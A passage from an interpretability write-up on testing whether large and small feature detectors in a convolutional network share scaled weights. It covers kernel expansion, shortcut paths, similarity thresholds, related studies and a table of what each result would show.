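Take a channel c that passed Longon's criteria in block 2.1. Block 2.0 produces In, where Longon places the small version, and block 2.1 produces Pre, so the comparison is between the weights of these two blocks. They differ in several ways:

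| | Weights behind In (block 2.0) | Weights behind Pre (block 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input channels | 64 | 128 |
| Spacing of the input grid | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Convolutions | 3 × 3 with stride 2, then 3 × 3 | 3 × 3, then 3 × 3 |
| Expanded kernel | 7 × 7 cells, reaching 12 pixels from the centre | 5 × 5 cells, reaching 16 pixels from the centre |
| Extra path | 1 × 1 shortcut | None before the residual sum |

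The two final convolutions read grids of equal spacing, but an exact copy at s = 2 doesn't fit in a 3 × 3 filter. Comparing expanded weights across both convolutions avoids part of this problem:

1. Include batch normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a fixed factor after training. The factors between the two convolutions affect how much each intermediate channel contributes, and a negative factor reverses its sign.
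2. Multiply the two convolutions in each block to get the expanded kernels.
3. In block 2.0, add the shortcut's weights to the central cell of the 7 × 7 kernel. The shortcut reads the same grid at exactly that position.
4. Pair the 64 channels that feed block 2.0 with scaled copies among the 128 that feed block 2.1, using responses to photographs.
5. Resample the 7 × 7 kernel with ρ = s × 4/8 = s/2 and compare it with the 5 × 5 kernel.

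Stride helps only partly. At s = 2, ρ is 1, so the kernels should be identical cell by cell, but the 5 × 5 kernel has no room for the 24 outer cells of the 7 × 7 kernel. The whole kernel fits only up to s = 16/12 ≈ 1.33. A larger copy could still be a good approximation if the outer weights are small. The test should therefore report what share of the total squared weight falls outside the frame and what share belongs to inputs with no partner, because high similarity is weak evidence if it covers only a tenth of the weights.

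The shortcut is a problem because only the small version has one. It carries a weighted sum of block 2.0's inputs directly into In, bypassing the ReLU between the convolutions. If most of In's response in channel c comes through the shortcut, the small pattern was already present in those inputs, and the circuit that detects it lies in an earlier stage. Cutting the shortcut and measuring the remaining response would show whether to look for the circuit in block 2.0. The comparison should use In's values before the ReLU at the end of block 2.0, since Pre does not pass through one.

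The expanded kernel of block 2.1 also provides a quick check for pooling. One of its 128 inputs is channel c of In, the supposed small detector. A large weight from this channel to channel c of Pre would suggest that the large detector uses the small one's output. This check can miss effects that depend on the ReLUs, so cutting the connection is the stronger test.

### How much similarity is enough

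No single cosine similarity works as a cut-off. In the worked example, 0.88 was an ordinary score for a kernel of the right general shape. The upper end also needs a reference, because noise and resampling keep even true copies below 1. If planted copies average 0.98 after further training, a score of 0.96 lies 80% of the way from the plain gradient's 0.88 to the planted copies' average.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a similar idea to decide whether two models solve a task in the same way. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 0 means the activations always do, and a score of 1 means the other model is indistinguishable from a variant.

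The method was tested on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once, with 100 variants of each algorithm. The four algorithms that sort the list had an average similarity score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count. The method therefore measured degrees of similarity, giving intermediate scores to related algorithms. Applying the same standard to scale would mean testing whether, after allowing for size, T(a) is any less similar to a than slightly altered copies of a are.

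Makou and colleagues show why low similarity between circuits does not prove that their mechanisms differ. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the same copying task, varying the frequency of the words. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. They conclude that their search selected among many equivalent sets of connections.

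These two studies concern language models, and their standards are mainly about function. Longon's claim is stricter because it is about circuitry. If a transplant works but the weights of a and T(a) do not match, the two detectors may perform the same computation at different sizes, but the claim that their weights match is still false for that pair.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to a further difficulty, which is that several mechanisms can each be sufficient for the same behaviour. For example, a large detector could have a scaled copy of the small detector's circuit and also pool the small detector's output, so removing either path might change little. Researchers would have to cut each path alone and then both together before ruling out pooling.

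### What each result would allow one to conclude

The table assumes that the test has found the planted copies and rejected the impostors, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The test misses planted copies | No conclusion about the network, whatever the other results |
| The response curves do not differ by a constant shift | The detectors are not scaled copies over the tested sizes |
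| Repeating or blurring the pattern has the same effect as enlarging it | The response to enlargement may reflect area or blur |
| The curves match, but the large detector fails without the small one's output | The large detector pools small ones |
| The curves match, but the inputs have no partners | Scaled copies with different circuits at this depth, unless the pairing missed features spread over several channels |
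| The kernels match, but the inputs do not | The detectors share a common filter shape, which is not scaled circuitry |
| Curves and inputs match, the weights do not, and the transplant works | Different weights that act alike; Longon's "must" is false for this pair |
| Curves and inputs match, but the weights do not and the transplant fails | Probably different mechanisms, if the resampling control succeeds |
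| Curves, inputs and weights match, but the transplant fails | Unresolved; the remaining differences in the weights may matter |
| Curves, inputs and weights match, and the transplant works | Scaled circuitry for this pair, at the tested depth and range of sizes |
| The same full match recurs across training runs and architectures | Scaled circuitry is a regular product of training, not an accident of one network |
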